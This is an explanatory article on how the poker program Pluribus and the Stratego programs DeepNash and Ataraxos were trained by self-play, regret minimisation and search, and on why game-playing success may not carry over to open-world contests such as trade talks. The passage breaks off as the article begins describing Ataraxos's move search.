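# What AI play in poker and Diplomacy shows about strategic skill outside games

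## What a game supplies that a real contest does not

Players hide what they know or intend in both poker and Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used both games to measure how well a program copes with opponents who are trying to outwit it. In 2019, the program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents in an online Diplomacy league. Both games are strategic contests, meaning that each party's best action depends on what other parties, with aims of their own, will do. Wage bargaining, price wars and crises between states are strategic contests too.

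Some arguments about AI risk assume that AI could outmanoeuvre people in real contests. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, including business, military and political strategy. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a government on geopolitics, and expects powerful AI to make diplomacy and military strategy substantially more effective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws an analogy between superhuman persuasion and the game of Go, in which AI systems beat people with strategies that even the best players had not envisioned.

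There is reason to doubt that such skill will arrive on its own. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, first learn by predicting text that people wrote. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people is enough for competence at many tasks but likely cannot alone produce superhuman intelligence across many important ones. The clearest gains beyond the human level have come where a program can check the result. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, a language model from Anthropic, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct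 a day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) places strategy beside science, law and medicine as a field in which people can no longer reliably grade work that surpasses their own. It treats the rules of Go, by contrast, as a perfect verifier, one that let a program reach superhuman skill with no human data. No such verifier exists for a plan for a trade negotiation. Poker and Diplomacy seem to resemble both Go and real contests. Opponents bluff and lie, as they do in real contests, and Pluribus learned to beat such opponents at poker without studying any human play. But the rules of both games give every finished match a score, and the programs learned at least partly from that score.

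### The rules of hold'em and of Diplomacy

Pluribus played no-limit Texas hold'em. Each hand begins with two forced bets, which give the players something to win, and each player gets two cards face down. Five shared cards are then dealt face up, first three together and then two more one at a time. There are four rounds of betting, one before any shared cards appear and one after each of the three deals. At each turn a player may fold (give up the hand and any money already in the pot), match the current bet or raise it. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes a version in which a bet can be any whole number of dollars from 100 to 10,000. If everyone else folds, the last player left takes the pot. Otherwise the pot goes to the remaining player with the best five-card hand, made from that player's two private cards and the five shared ones.

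In Diplomacy, seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey in 1901. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres. Russia starts with four units (armies and fleets) and every other power with three, according to the rules in Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a version of the game for language models. Each spring and autumn turn opens with private one-to-one talks, in which players may promise anything and no promise is binding. Then all players submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. Every unit has a strength of one and each support adds one, so an attacker needs a supporter to beat an unsupported defender. The supporter may belong to another player, which is why the talks matter. In winter, players build or disband units to match the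 number of supply centres they own.

A player who gains 18 centres wins outright and takes the whole score. Far more often, nobody does and the game ends by agreement or at a set date. In the league that Cicero entered, play stopped at the end of 1908 and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would receive about 59, 33 and 8 per cent of the score.

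### Basic terms

Both games contain hidden information, facts that some players know and others do not. In hold'em these are the cards in an opponent's hand, and in Diplomacy they include what two rivals have just promised each other. A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in poker between two people playing for money. Diplomacy is less simple because seven players divide a fixed total. They cannot all gain, but two allies can both gain at the expense of a third.

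A policy, also called a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a poker player's policy with two aces might be to raise nine times in ten and call the rest of the time. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when both choose each option a third of the time.

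A simulator is a program that computes the result of any set of actions and can be rerun at will. Given seven sets of Diplomacy orders, it returns the next map, and a researcher can then try other orders from the same position. When the simulated game ends, the rules assign it a score, such as the dollars won in a poker hand. Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher scores. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing copies of itself. Pluribus began by playing at random and improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.

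Self-play can also train a value function, which estimates how well a player will do from a given position. It might estimate that a Diplomacy player with ten centres and a weak neighbour will get 40 per cent of the final score. Search means computing ahead from the current position before choosing an action. A chess program does this when it tries out lines several moves deep and compares the resulting positions.

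### The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games

In a finite, two-player, zero-sum game, certain self-play algorithms, given enough computing power, provably converge to a policy that no opponent can beat on average over many games. The game must also be balanced, meaning that either the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the better seat.

The reason lies in a result that John von Neumann published in 1928, the minimax theorem. Let μ be the first player's policy, ν the second player's, and R(μ, ν) the payoff to the first player, which the second player loses. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), the theorem reads:

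$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\mathbb{E}\big[R(\mu,\nu)\big]=\min_{\nu}\max_{\mu}\mathbb{E}\big[R(\mu,\nu)\big]$$

The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee when the opponent knows the policy μ and picks the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest average payoff the second player can hold the first to when the second player's policy is the one known in advance. Because the two are equal, the game has a single value, and a player who follows an equilibrium policy gets at least that value on average against any opponent. In a balanced game the value is zero, so a player could publish an equilibrium policy in advance and still not lose on average.

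Researchers measure the distance from this ideal as exploitability, which is how much a player loses on average, relative to equilibrium, against the best possible reply. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, does worst against an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player loses an average of a quarter of a point per round. Exploitability is zero at equilibrium, and *Student of Games* (2021) describes such play as perfect defence. An equilibrium player at rock-paper-scissors doesn't win on average either, but in more complex games such as poker, equilibrium play makes money because opponents make mistakes that lose money against it.

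Self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. If each new version of a program learns the best reply to the previous version, then in rock-paper-scissors it cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, proves that if such a sequence settles, it settles on an equilibrium, but shows that it need not settle, even in games without hidden information. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that self-play in poker can also cycle and leave a policy that is easy to exploit. One remedy is to average the strategies over many rounds, since the cycling player chooses each option a third of the time, which is the equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the algorithm behind Pluribus, uses a more refined version of this idea, and in two-player zero-sum games its average strategy provably converges to an equilibrium.

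The guarantee makes the opponent's psychology irrelevant. A policy that holds up against every possible opponent holds up against people, so the program can train on copies of itself without ever playing a human. It can no longer rely on this when there is a third player. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a game in which several players each pick a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space the players evenly, and players who each work out a different one will end up badly placed. The problem is worse in Diplomacy because a player needs allies. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play without human data may lead to conduct that clashes with what human allies expect, and that even infinite computing power would not fix this. The guarantee does not cover six-player poker either,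 so the evidence that Pluribus plays well had to come from matches against people.

### Five things that the rules provide

A game gives a program that is learning to play it at least five things:

- The set of actions is closed. A hold'em player can fold, match a bet or raise it, and nothing else.
- The rules double as an exact simulator. A program can return to any decision and compute what another choice would have led to, with every hidden card in view.
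- Each game ends in a final score, which all the players accept.
- The rivals are known and so are their aims. Everyone at a poker table wants chips, and no newcomer joins in the middle of a hand. How the rivals will play remains unknown, and self-play fills that gap with copies.
- Retries are cheap and have no practical limit. A program can lose a million games in training and owe nobody anything.

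An open-world contest is a strategic contest with no complete list of permitted actions, no exact simulator and no agreed final score. Trade talks between Canada and the United States are an example. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced an end to "all trade negotiations" with Canada over a television advertisement, as Weissert, Kim and Gillies (2025) reported in *‘I can play dirtier than they can, you know’*. A Canadian province had sponsored the advertisement, so the action that halted the talks came from outside the negotiating teams. A simulator built beforehand would almost certainly not have included it as a possible move. Talks later resumed, then collapsed in August 2026 when Canada walked away over last-minute terms.

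*Canada makes case for U.S. trade deal sooner rather than later* (Kapelos, Ha and Walsh, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Canada's negotiators were arguing in a private meeting for a near-term deal. The alternative was to wait out the last two years of the Trump administration and bear the economic pain. A Diplomacy program with two such options could play out both thousands of times, whereas the Canadian government could choose only once and would never see what the other choice would have brought.

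The trade talks also had no score to maximise. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised to accept only a deal "in the interests of Canadians", but nobody has fixed how many jobs in car plants would make up for a given loss to farmers. The talks had no set end either. *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process* (Van Dyk, 2026) reports that in July the United States had declined to extend the North American trade pact, which set off a process of annual reviews. The other side's aims changed too. "The United States fundamentally changed its trade objectives," Carney said (quoted in Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). When the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, then said "we are close" (Global News, 2026, *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says*), the remark could have been a forecast or a bargaining move,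 and there would be no showdown, like the one at the end of a poker hand, to settle which.

Some real contests have more structure than this one. An auction has a list of permitted bids and a winner, and Brown and Sandholm note that people have applied equilibrium concepts to auctions, cybersecurity and pricing. In practice, the gap between games and real contests is still wide. Silver and Sutton list poker and Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, among the successes of reinforcement learning, but they write that agents trained in simulators did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones with many ill-defined rewards. They expect agents to do so by learning from measurements taken in the world, such as profit or exam results.

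### Human-level, better than most, superhuman

Accounts of these programs often conflate three claims. A program plays at human level if its results fall within the range of competent human players. It is better than most players if it outscores most of a particular field, and how much that means depends on who was in the field. To be superhuman, it must beat the best human players over enough games to rule out luck.

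Pluribus met the superhuman standard because its winnings were statistically significant against professionals who had each won more than a million dollars playing poker. Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero's play as "human-level" in the title of their paper and claimed no more than that. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of league participants who had played more than one game. It was therefore better than most players in that league, but the ranking doesn't show how it would fare against the world's best.

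Even a superhuman result is weaker than the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games. AI systems beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but people learned to beat the systems after playing against them more. Brown and Sandholm suggest this happened because the methods that produced the systems were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so the systems may have had weaknesses that opponents could find.

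## Pluribus: superhuman poker from self-play alone

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus on the methods of an earlier program, Libratus, which played two-player no-limit hold'em. In 2017 Libratus beat four professionals over a combined 120,000 hands, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games applied to Libratus, so its developers knew to aim as close to equilibrium as their computers allowed. This took about 15 million core hours (one processor core running for one hour is a core hour).

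The guarantee does not hold in six-player poker, and the game grows exponentially with the number of players. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up equilibrium as the goal and aimed for a program that consistently beat elite professionals. They still used counterfactual regret minimisation, the family of algorithms that had worked for two players.

### Regret matching

The algorithm extends a simpler procedure called regret matching. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains it with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round. Suppose a player chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper and the player loses a dollar. The regret for an action is the amount it would have earned minus the amount the chosen action earned. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won a dollar, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. In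 the next round the player picks each action with a probability proportional to its regret, which gives 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

Say the player then picks scissors and loses to rock. This round's regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. Added to the earlier ones, they make 1, 3 and 2, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. In general, if $R^{t}(a)$ is the total regret for action $a$ after $t$ rounds, the probability of playing $a$ in the next round is

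$$\sigma^{t+1}(a)=\frac{\max\{0,R^{t}(a)\}}{\sum_{b}\max\{0,R^{t}(b)\}}$$

An action with negative total regret gets a probability of zero, unless no action has positive regret. In that case, the player chooses among all the actions with equal probability.

An opponent who knew about this rule could do the same sums, see which option the player favoured and exploit it. The rule does work as a training method, with two copies of a program both following it. The probabilities swing erratically from round to round, but their average over all rounds converges to the equilibrium of a third for each option.

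### From one choice to a whole hand

A poker hand is a chain of decisions, and the players cannot see each other's cards. Counterfactual regret minimisation deals with this by keeping separate regrets for each situation a player could face, as defined by the player's two private cards, the shared cards so far and all the bets. The player must choose each action with the same probability whatever the opponents are holding, because the player cannot tell those cases apart.

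There are far too many possible deals to work through them all, so Pluribus used a Monte Carlo version of the algorithm, which learns from random samples. One iteration runs as follows:

1. The program picks one of the six copies as the "traverser", the player whose strategy it will update, and deals a random hand.
2. Whenever the traverser has a decision to make, the program tries each available action and plays the hand on from there. It draws the other copies' replies at random from their current strategies, and the remaining shared cards at random from the deck.
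3. At the end of each branch, the rules determine how much the traverser has won or lost.
4. The program works back from these payoffs. For each decision it computes the average value of the traverser's current strategy, and it adds to each action's regret the difference between that action's value and the average.
5. The next time this situation comes up, the traverser chooses by regret matching.

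Suppose the traverser is equally likely to fold, call (match the bet) or raise. In one deal, folding would lose $100, calling would win $200 and raising would win $500. The average is $200, so the regret for folding falls by 300, the regret for calling doesn't change and the regret for raising rises by 300. In another deal, an opponent has better cards and raising loses heavily. Over many deals, the regrets come to reflect how well each action does against the full range of hands opponents could have at that point, weighted by how often they reach it with each hand.

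The values are counterfactual because most of them come from branches that the traverser's actual choice would have ruled out. Facebook AI's *Pluribus, first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* (2019) explains that the program can compute them because it is playing against copies of itself. The program looks up its own strategy for the opponent's position to find out how that opponent would have answered a raise.

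Two shortcuts made training faster. The first reduced the influence of the earliest iterations, whose results are misleading because every copy is still playing at random. In ordinary counterfactual regret minimisation, the first iteration still has a weight of $1/T$ after $T$ iterations, so its influence takes a long time to fade. Early in training, Pluribus instead weighted each iteration by its number, which reduces the first iteration's weight to $2/(T(T+1))$. After 1,000 iterations, that is about one part in 500,000, compared with one in 1,000. The second shortcut was to skip actions with extremely negative regret in 95 per cent of iterations. In the supplement to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm estimate that the weighting made training about three times as fast and that their changes to the skipping roughly doubled its speed.

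### The blueprint

Even with sampling, the full game was too big. If suits are interchangeable, there are only 169 starting hands, but by the last betting round there are about 2.4 billion combinations of private and shared cards. Brown and Sandholm sorted the combinations in each round after the first into 200 groups, and the program treated all combinations in a group as identical. A straight (five cards in sequence) up to the nine might share a group with a straight up to the ten.

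The developers also limited Pluribus to considering between one and 14 raise sizes at each decision, since there is little difference between betting $200 and $201. They chose these sizes by hand, keeping the ones that earlier versions of the program had used with significant probability.

Self-play in this smaller game produced the "blueprint", a strategy for every situation in the game. Computing it took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, less than a thousandth of what Libratus needed. Brown and Sandholm put the cost at about $144 at the cloud-computing prices of the time.

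### Search during play

Pluribus normally followed the blueprint only in the first betting round. From the second round on, it used search to work out a more detailed strategy for the hand in progress, without grouping any cards in the current round. Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, which takes too much computation when several players are still in. Pluribus could stop earlier, for example at the start of the next betting round. Brown and Sandholm estimate that this depth limit cut the computation and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

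Chess programs also stop early and estimate the value of the position they have reached. This method fails when players have hidden information. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, for example, the first player secretly commits to a choice before the second player chooses. If the first player looks one step ahead and assumes the second will pick each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero. Always playing rock then looks as good as anything else, although a real opponent would soon switch to paper.

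Pluribus avoided this trap by allowing for a change of strategy beyond the depth limit. At that point each player still in the hand, including Pluribus, could choose among four ways of playing the rest of it:

- the blueprint itself
- the blueprint with a bias towards folding
- the blueprint with a bias towards calling
- the blueprint with a bias towards raising

The program created each bias by multiplying the probability of the favoured action by five and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. When folding was favoured, a 20 per cent chance of folding became about 56 per cent. If Pluribus's plan for the next few bets was lopsided, one of these alternatives would exploit it during the search, and the regrets would move the plan back towards balance.

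The search also needs an estimate of which cards each player might hold. There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and Pluribus kept a probability for each pair for every player, including itself as an outsider would see it. It updated these with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose its strategy always raises with a pair of aces and raises one time in ten with a seven and a two. After an opponent raises, the probability of any particular pair of aces, relative to that of any particular seven and two, is ten times what it was before. Pluribus used its own strategy in this calculation, assuming that every opponent had been playing as it would have played in their seat.

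Finally, Pluribus computed a strategy for every hand it could have at that point before looking up the action for the hand it actually had. This kept its bets from giving its cards away. A single search took between one and 33 seconds on a machine with 28 cores. In answers that gwern collected in *Pluribus*, a discussion thread about the paper, Brown said that a strong six-player program would probably have been infeasible without search.

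### Why Pluribus bluffs

Pluribus did not need insight into its opponents to bluff, though the Wall Street Journal's report on the program, Hernandez's *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (2019), described deception as "a key human skill". Bluffing follows from the payoffs, as a simple case shows.

Suppose two players are left in the final betting round and the pot is $100. The first player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and knows which. The second player has a hand that beats only the worthless one. The first player bets $100, and the second must call or fold.

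Let $b$ be the fraction of the first player's bets that are bluffs. A call wins $200 against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses $100 against the strong hand. Folding is worth nothing, so calling and folding are equally good when

$$200b-100(1-b)=0,\quad\text{or}\quad b=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

The second player should always call if more than a third of the bets are bluffs, and always fold if fewer are.

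Now let $f$ be the probability that the second player folds. A bluff wins the $100 pot when the second player folds and loses the $100 bet when the second player calls. Giving up is worth nothing, so a bluff breaks even when

$$100f-100(1-f)=0,\quad\text{or}\quad f=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

In equilibrium, then, one bet in three is a bluff and the second player folds half the time. Both rates depend on the size of the bet. With a bet of $50 into the same pot, one bet in four should be a bluff and the second player should fold a third of the time.

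The bluffs themselves make no money on average, but they give the opponent a reason to call when the player has a strong hand. A player who never bluffed would win only the $100 pot with a strong hand, because a sensible opponent would always fold. With the right number of bluffs, a strong hand wins $100 half the time and $200 the other half, for an average of $150.

Regret matching can find this balance without any concept of deceit. If the copies fold too often, bluffing with a worthless hand earns more than giving up, so the regret for not bluffing grows and the program bluffs more. Calling then becomes more profitable, so the copies call more. The calculation does not describe any particular opponent's nerves, habits or beliefs. The matches were online, and Brown said that Pluribus took no account of how long its opponents paused before acting.

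This account fits what Darren Elias, a professional who played against Pluribus, told Carnegie Mellon University. He said its main strength was mixing its actions at random in the right proportions. People try to do the same, he said, but "most people just can't" do it consistently.

### The matches against professionals

In the first experiment, five professionals at a time, from a group of 13, played against one copy of Pluribus. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. They knew which player was the program, and each kept the same alias throughout, so they could study each other's habits and Pluribus's. To encourage them to play well, the researchers divided $50,000 among them according to their results.

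Luck matters so much in poker that 10,000 hands are too few to judge a player by winnings alone, so the researchers used a method called AIVAT to remove some of the luck. If Pluribus is dealt a pair of aces, AIVAT subtracts an estimate of what the aces are worth from its result, and it adds to the result for a bad deal. The probability of each card is known, so these corrections cancel out over many hands and do not favour either side. AIVAT also corrects for Pluribus's own random choices and takes account of how it would have done with the other hands it could have held. In practice this cuts the variance by a factor of about nine, which makes 10,000 hands about as informative as 90,000 without the correction.

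In the second experiment, Elias and Chris Ferguson, a winner of the World Series of Poker main event, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. To further reduce the effect of luck, the researchers replayed each hand with a sixth copy in the human's seat and compared the results. Facebook AI later added a third player, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker.

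Win rates in poker are usually measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, here $100, so a win rate of 48 would be worth $4.80 a hand if the chips were real money.

| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 |
| Elias and Ferguson together | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 |
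| Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 |
| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 |
| Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

The standard errors are large. In the first experiment, a range of two standard errors either side of the estimate runs from slightly below zero to almost 100. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which can show only that Pluribus was better than its opponents, not that it was worse, and got a p-value of 0.028. A program that only broke even on average would do at least this well about 3 per cent of the time. A two-tailed test would have narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold. But the match against Elias and Ferguson was a separate test with a p-value of 0.014, and luck is unlikely to explain both results, so it is fair to call Pluribus superhuman, though the size of its advantage is uncertain. The 5,000 hands against Loeliger do not show that Pluribus was the better player.

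The results also don't show which of the 13 professionals did best. AIVAT can't be applied to their results because it requires the probabilities behind a player's choices, which are unknown for humans. The professional who played the most hands won an average of 142 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but the standard error was 86 thousandths.

Pluribus did not learn from human games, but strong players helped improve it by finding weaknesses that self-play had left. Elias played an early version and found flaws, including a tendency to bluff too often, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Hold 'em or fold 'em*. The researchers modified and retrained the program after he and other players made suggestions.

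### Six players and a fixed strategy

With six players, counterfactual regret minimisation still has some provable properties. Brown and Sandholm note that its average performance over training comes to match that of the best single strategy in hindsight, and that it eliminates actions that are always worse than some alternative. Neither property guarantees that the resulting strategy won't lose on average against five other players.

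Regret matching converges in general to a coarse correlated equilibrium, as Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. This can be pictured as a mediator who draws a joint plan at random and tells each player their part, where no player could gain by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to a single action. A poker table has no mediator, and if the other players choose independently, one player's part of the plan may do badly.

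Pluribus was also limited because it played a fixed strategy and never adapted to its opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who notices that an opponent always plays rock can win every round with paper. Pluribus did not exploit patterns like this. Brown and Sandholm chose this design for two reasons. A player who moves away from equilibrium to exploit a weakness can be exploited in turn, and existing methods for learning an opponent's weaknesses needed too many hands to do it as well as people.

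The professionals could adapt to Pluribus, but doing so doesn't seem to have helped them. Brown said its results showed no sign of decline over the 10,000 hands. A commenter in the thread that gwern started reported that one of the professionals thought Pluribus "definitely had holes", but if it did, nobody exploited them enough to stop it winning. The match lasted twelve days, which is short compared with the years that a business or a government may spend studying a rival.

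### Why it worked without the guarantee

The usual explanation is that poker gives players little room to cooperate. Facebook AI noted that they have "limited opportunity" to communicate and collude, and warned that self-play algorithms can fail even in very simple coordination games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) likewise describes six-player poker as "highly adversarial". A poker player doesn't need an ally's help to win a pot, so it matters little whether the others share the conventions that Pluribus developed by playing against copies of itself. Shared conventions matter a great deal in Diplomacy, and Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues found in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) that a program trained by self-play alone did slightly worse than average among opponents modelled on human play.

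It probably also helps that good players fold most of their hands early, which often leaves only two players in the pot. The rest of the hand is then a two-player zero-sum game, the kind the algorithm was designed for.

This explanation is plausible, but the matches did not test it. Poker's rules forbid collusion, and the researchers asked the professionals not to collude. The five copies that faced Elias and Ferguson could not team up against them either, because Pluribus didn't know who its opponents were and never adjusted to them. The experiments therefore show how well Pluribus plays when all the players are playing for themselves, but not how it would fare if two opponents secretly worked together against it.

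### What the method needs from the rules

Counterfactual regret minimisation depends mainly on knowing the payoffs of actions the player did not take. To compute these payoffs, Pluribus needed a simulator that could restore an earlier position with the same hidden cards, access to a strategy for each opponent, and a rule for dividing the pot.

Unlike Pluribus in self-play, a company that cuts its prices never learns what it would have sold at the old price, or how its competitors would have responded. It could build a model to estimate these missing figures and run the same algorithm on them. The algorithm would then find a good strategy for the model, but any error in the model's payoffs would cause errors in the regrets it calculates.

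The method also requires knowing what actions are possible. If Pluribus had prepared for bets of $100 and $200 and an opponent bet $150, it added the new bet to its model and searched again. It could do this because the rules of poker specify what a $150 bet would lead to, but a negotiation has no rules that do the same for a new offer.

Sandholm has founded companies to apply this line of research to fields that include business and defence. Michael Wellman, a University of Michigan computer scientist who was not involved in Pluribus, saw promise in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders each have limited knowledge of what the other is doing, but he called the use of these techniques there "a promise that is yet to be kept". When Pluribus appeared, Cade Metz of the New York Times pointed out that cybersecurity has no clear-cut rules or point system.

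## Ataraxos: Stratego and hidden information on a large scale

Pluribus could keep a probability for every hand an opponent might hold because there are only 1,326 pairs of private cards. In Stratego, a two-player board wargame, each side hides the identity of its whole army. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to reach superhuman play in Stratego. The researchers released the work in November 2025, and it appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, 2026).

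### An army of unknown pieces

Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board. The opponent can see where the pieces stand but not what they are. The players take turns moving one piece, usually by one square. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their pieces, and the one with the lower rank leaves the board. If the ranks are equal, both leave. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the 10, the strongest, if it attacks first. A Bomb cannot move, and only a Miner can remove it. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving the opponent with no legal move.

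An army has 12 types of piece, including eight Scouts and six Bombs. The number of different ways to arrange it is

$$\frac{40!}{8!\,6!\,5!\,(4!)^{3}\,3!\,2!}\approx 1.4\times 10^{33}$$

where the denominator removes the orderings of identical pieces. A computer that checked a billion arrangements a second would need about 45 million billion years to go through them once. Moves and battles rule out many arrangements as the game goes on (a piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag), but for most of a game far too many remain to list.

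Pluribus relies on such lists, both of the hands a player might hold and of the situations for which it stores regrets. Gabriele Farina, the Ataraxos paper's senior author, told Zewe that Stratego produces "an explosion of possible universes" and that poker techniques could not scale to it.

Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game, so it has a policy that no opponent can beat on average, but computing anything close to that policy is difficult.

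### DeepNash

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's program DeepNash. DeepNash used a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts. The network computed a probability for each move directly from what a player can see, without search or an explicit estimate of the hidden pieces. It needed no separate record for each situation, because what a network learns in one position carries over to similar ones.

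To keep self-play from cycling, Perolat and colleagues used a training method that repeats three steps:

1. Change the game's score so that each player pays for straying from a reference policy and gains when the opponent strays from theirs.
2. Let both players learn in the changed game until their policies settle, which they provably do in simple games.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference policies and start again.

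If $r$ is the ordinary score, the changed score for player $i$, whose opponent is $-i$, is

$$r^{i}-\eta\log\frac{\pi^{i}(a^{i})}{\pi^{i}_{\text{ref}}(a^{i})}+\eta\log\frac{\pi^{-i}(a^{-i})}{\pi^{-i}_{\text{ref}}(a^{-i})}$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability a player gives to the action they took, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is its probability under the reference policy, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Both start with a reference policy of showing heads 99.9 per cent of the time. After the first pass, one player shows heads about 90 per cent of the time and the other about 26 per cent. Further passes bring both towards the equilibrium of 50 per cent.

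DeepNash learned to bluff in this way, as Pluribus had. In one game it chased an enemy 8 with a Scout, a piece of rank 2, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent sent its Spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost the Spy. DeepNash also learned to value hidden information, sometimes more than pieces. In another game it had lost a 7 and an 8 but had revealed none of its remaining pieces, while the opponent had revealed most of its strongest ones. DeepNash's value function put its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and it won.

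Nobody can measure how exploitable a Stratego program is, because finding the best reply to it takes too much computation, so the evidence has to come from matches. In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and placed third in the site's all-time ranking. Sokota and colleagues point out that most players had left Gravon by then. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to probe it for weaknesses. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

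DeepNash and Ataraxos have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and learned that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

### Self-play at lower cost

Ataraxos also learned without human games. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. The move network also serves as a value function, estimating the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. As the program plays itself, training raises the probability of moves that turn out better than the network had estimated.

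Like DeepNash, Ataraxos used a penalty to prevent cycling. The penalty was for straying from a fixed reference policy for moves, which picked a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. It was strong at first and then faded, and the updates to the move network shrank with it. When Sokota and colleagues let the penalty fade too slowly, the program's play remained underdeveloped. When it faded too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then became predictable and often easy to exploit.

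The researchers also trained the move network only on the moves whose results differed most from what had been predicted, at most a quarter of the total. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. It also made the final program stronger, though they could not explain why.

The main training run took 163 million games and one week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Sokota and colleagues wrote their own simulator for it, designed to update about 10 million boards a second. They put the total training cost at less than $8,000 in 2025 prices. DeepNash needed about 5.5 billion games. They estimate, partly from what one of its developers remembered, that its training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

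### Estimating the hidden pieces

When self-play had finished, Sokota and colleagues trained a belief network to estimate what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Its input is everything a player could know, including which pieces have moved, which have fled from a known piece and which have passed up a chance to attack. It then goes through the hidden pieces one at a time. If $x$ is what the player knows and $h_1,\dots,h_n$ are the types of the hidden pieces, the probability of a complete army is

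$$P(h_1,\dots,h_n\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(h_i\mid h_1,\dots,h_{i-1},x)$$

Each prediction constrains the later ones. An army has only one Spy, so if the network has predicted that the first piece is the Spy, it should give every other piece almost no chance of being the Spy. The program needs at most 40 predictions to sample a plausible army, and it never has to list the other possible armies.

The simulator has the true identity of every piece in every self-play game, so the program can compare each of the belief network's predictions with the truth and adjust the network to make the truth more probable. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. If a piece is the Spy and the network gave that a 10 per cent chance, the penalty is about 2.3. At 50 per cent, it is about 0.7. Training the belief network took four days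 on four processors.

### Search over sampled armies

Ataraxos combines the networks when it chooses a move:

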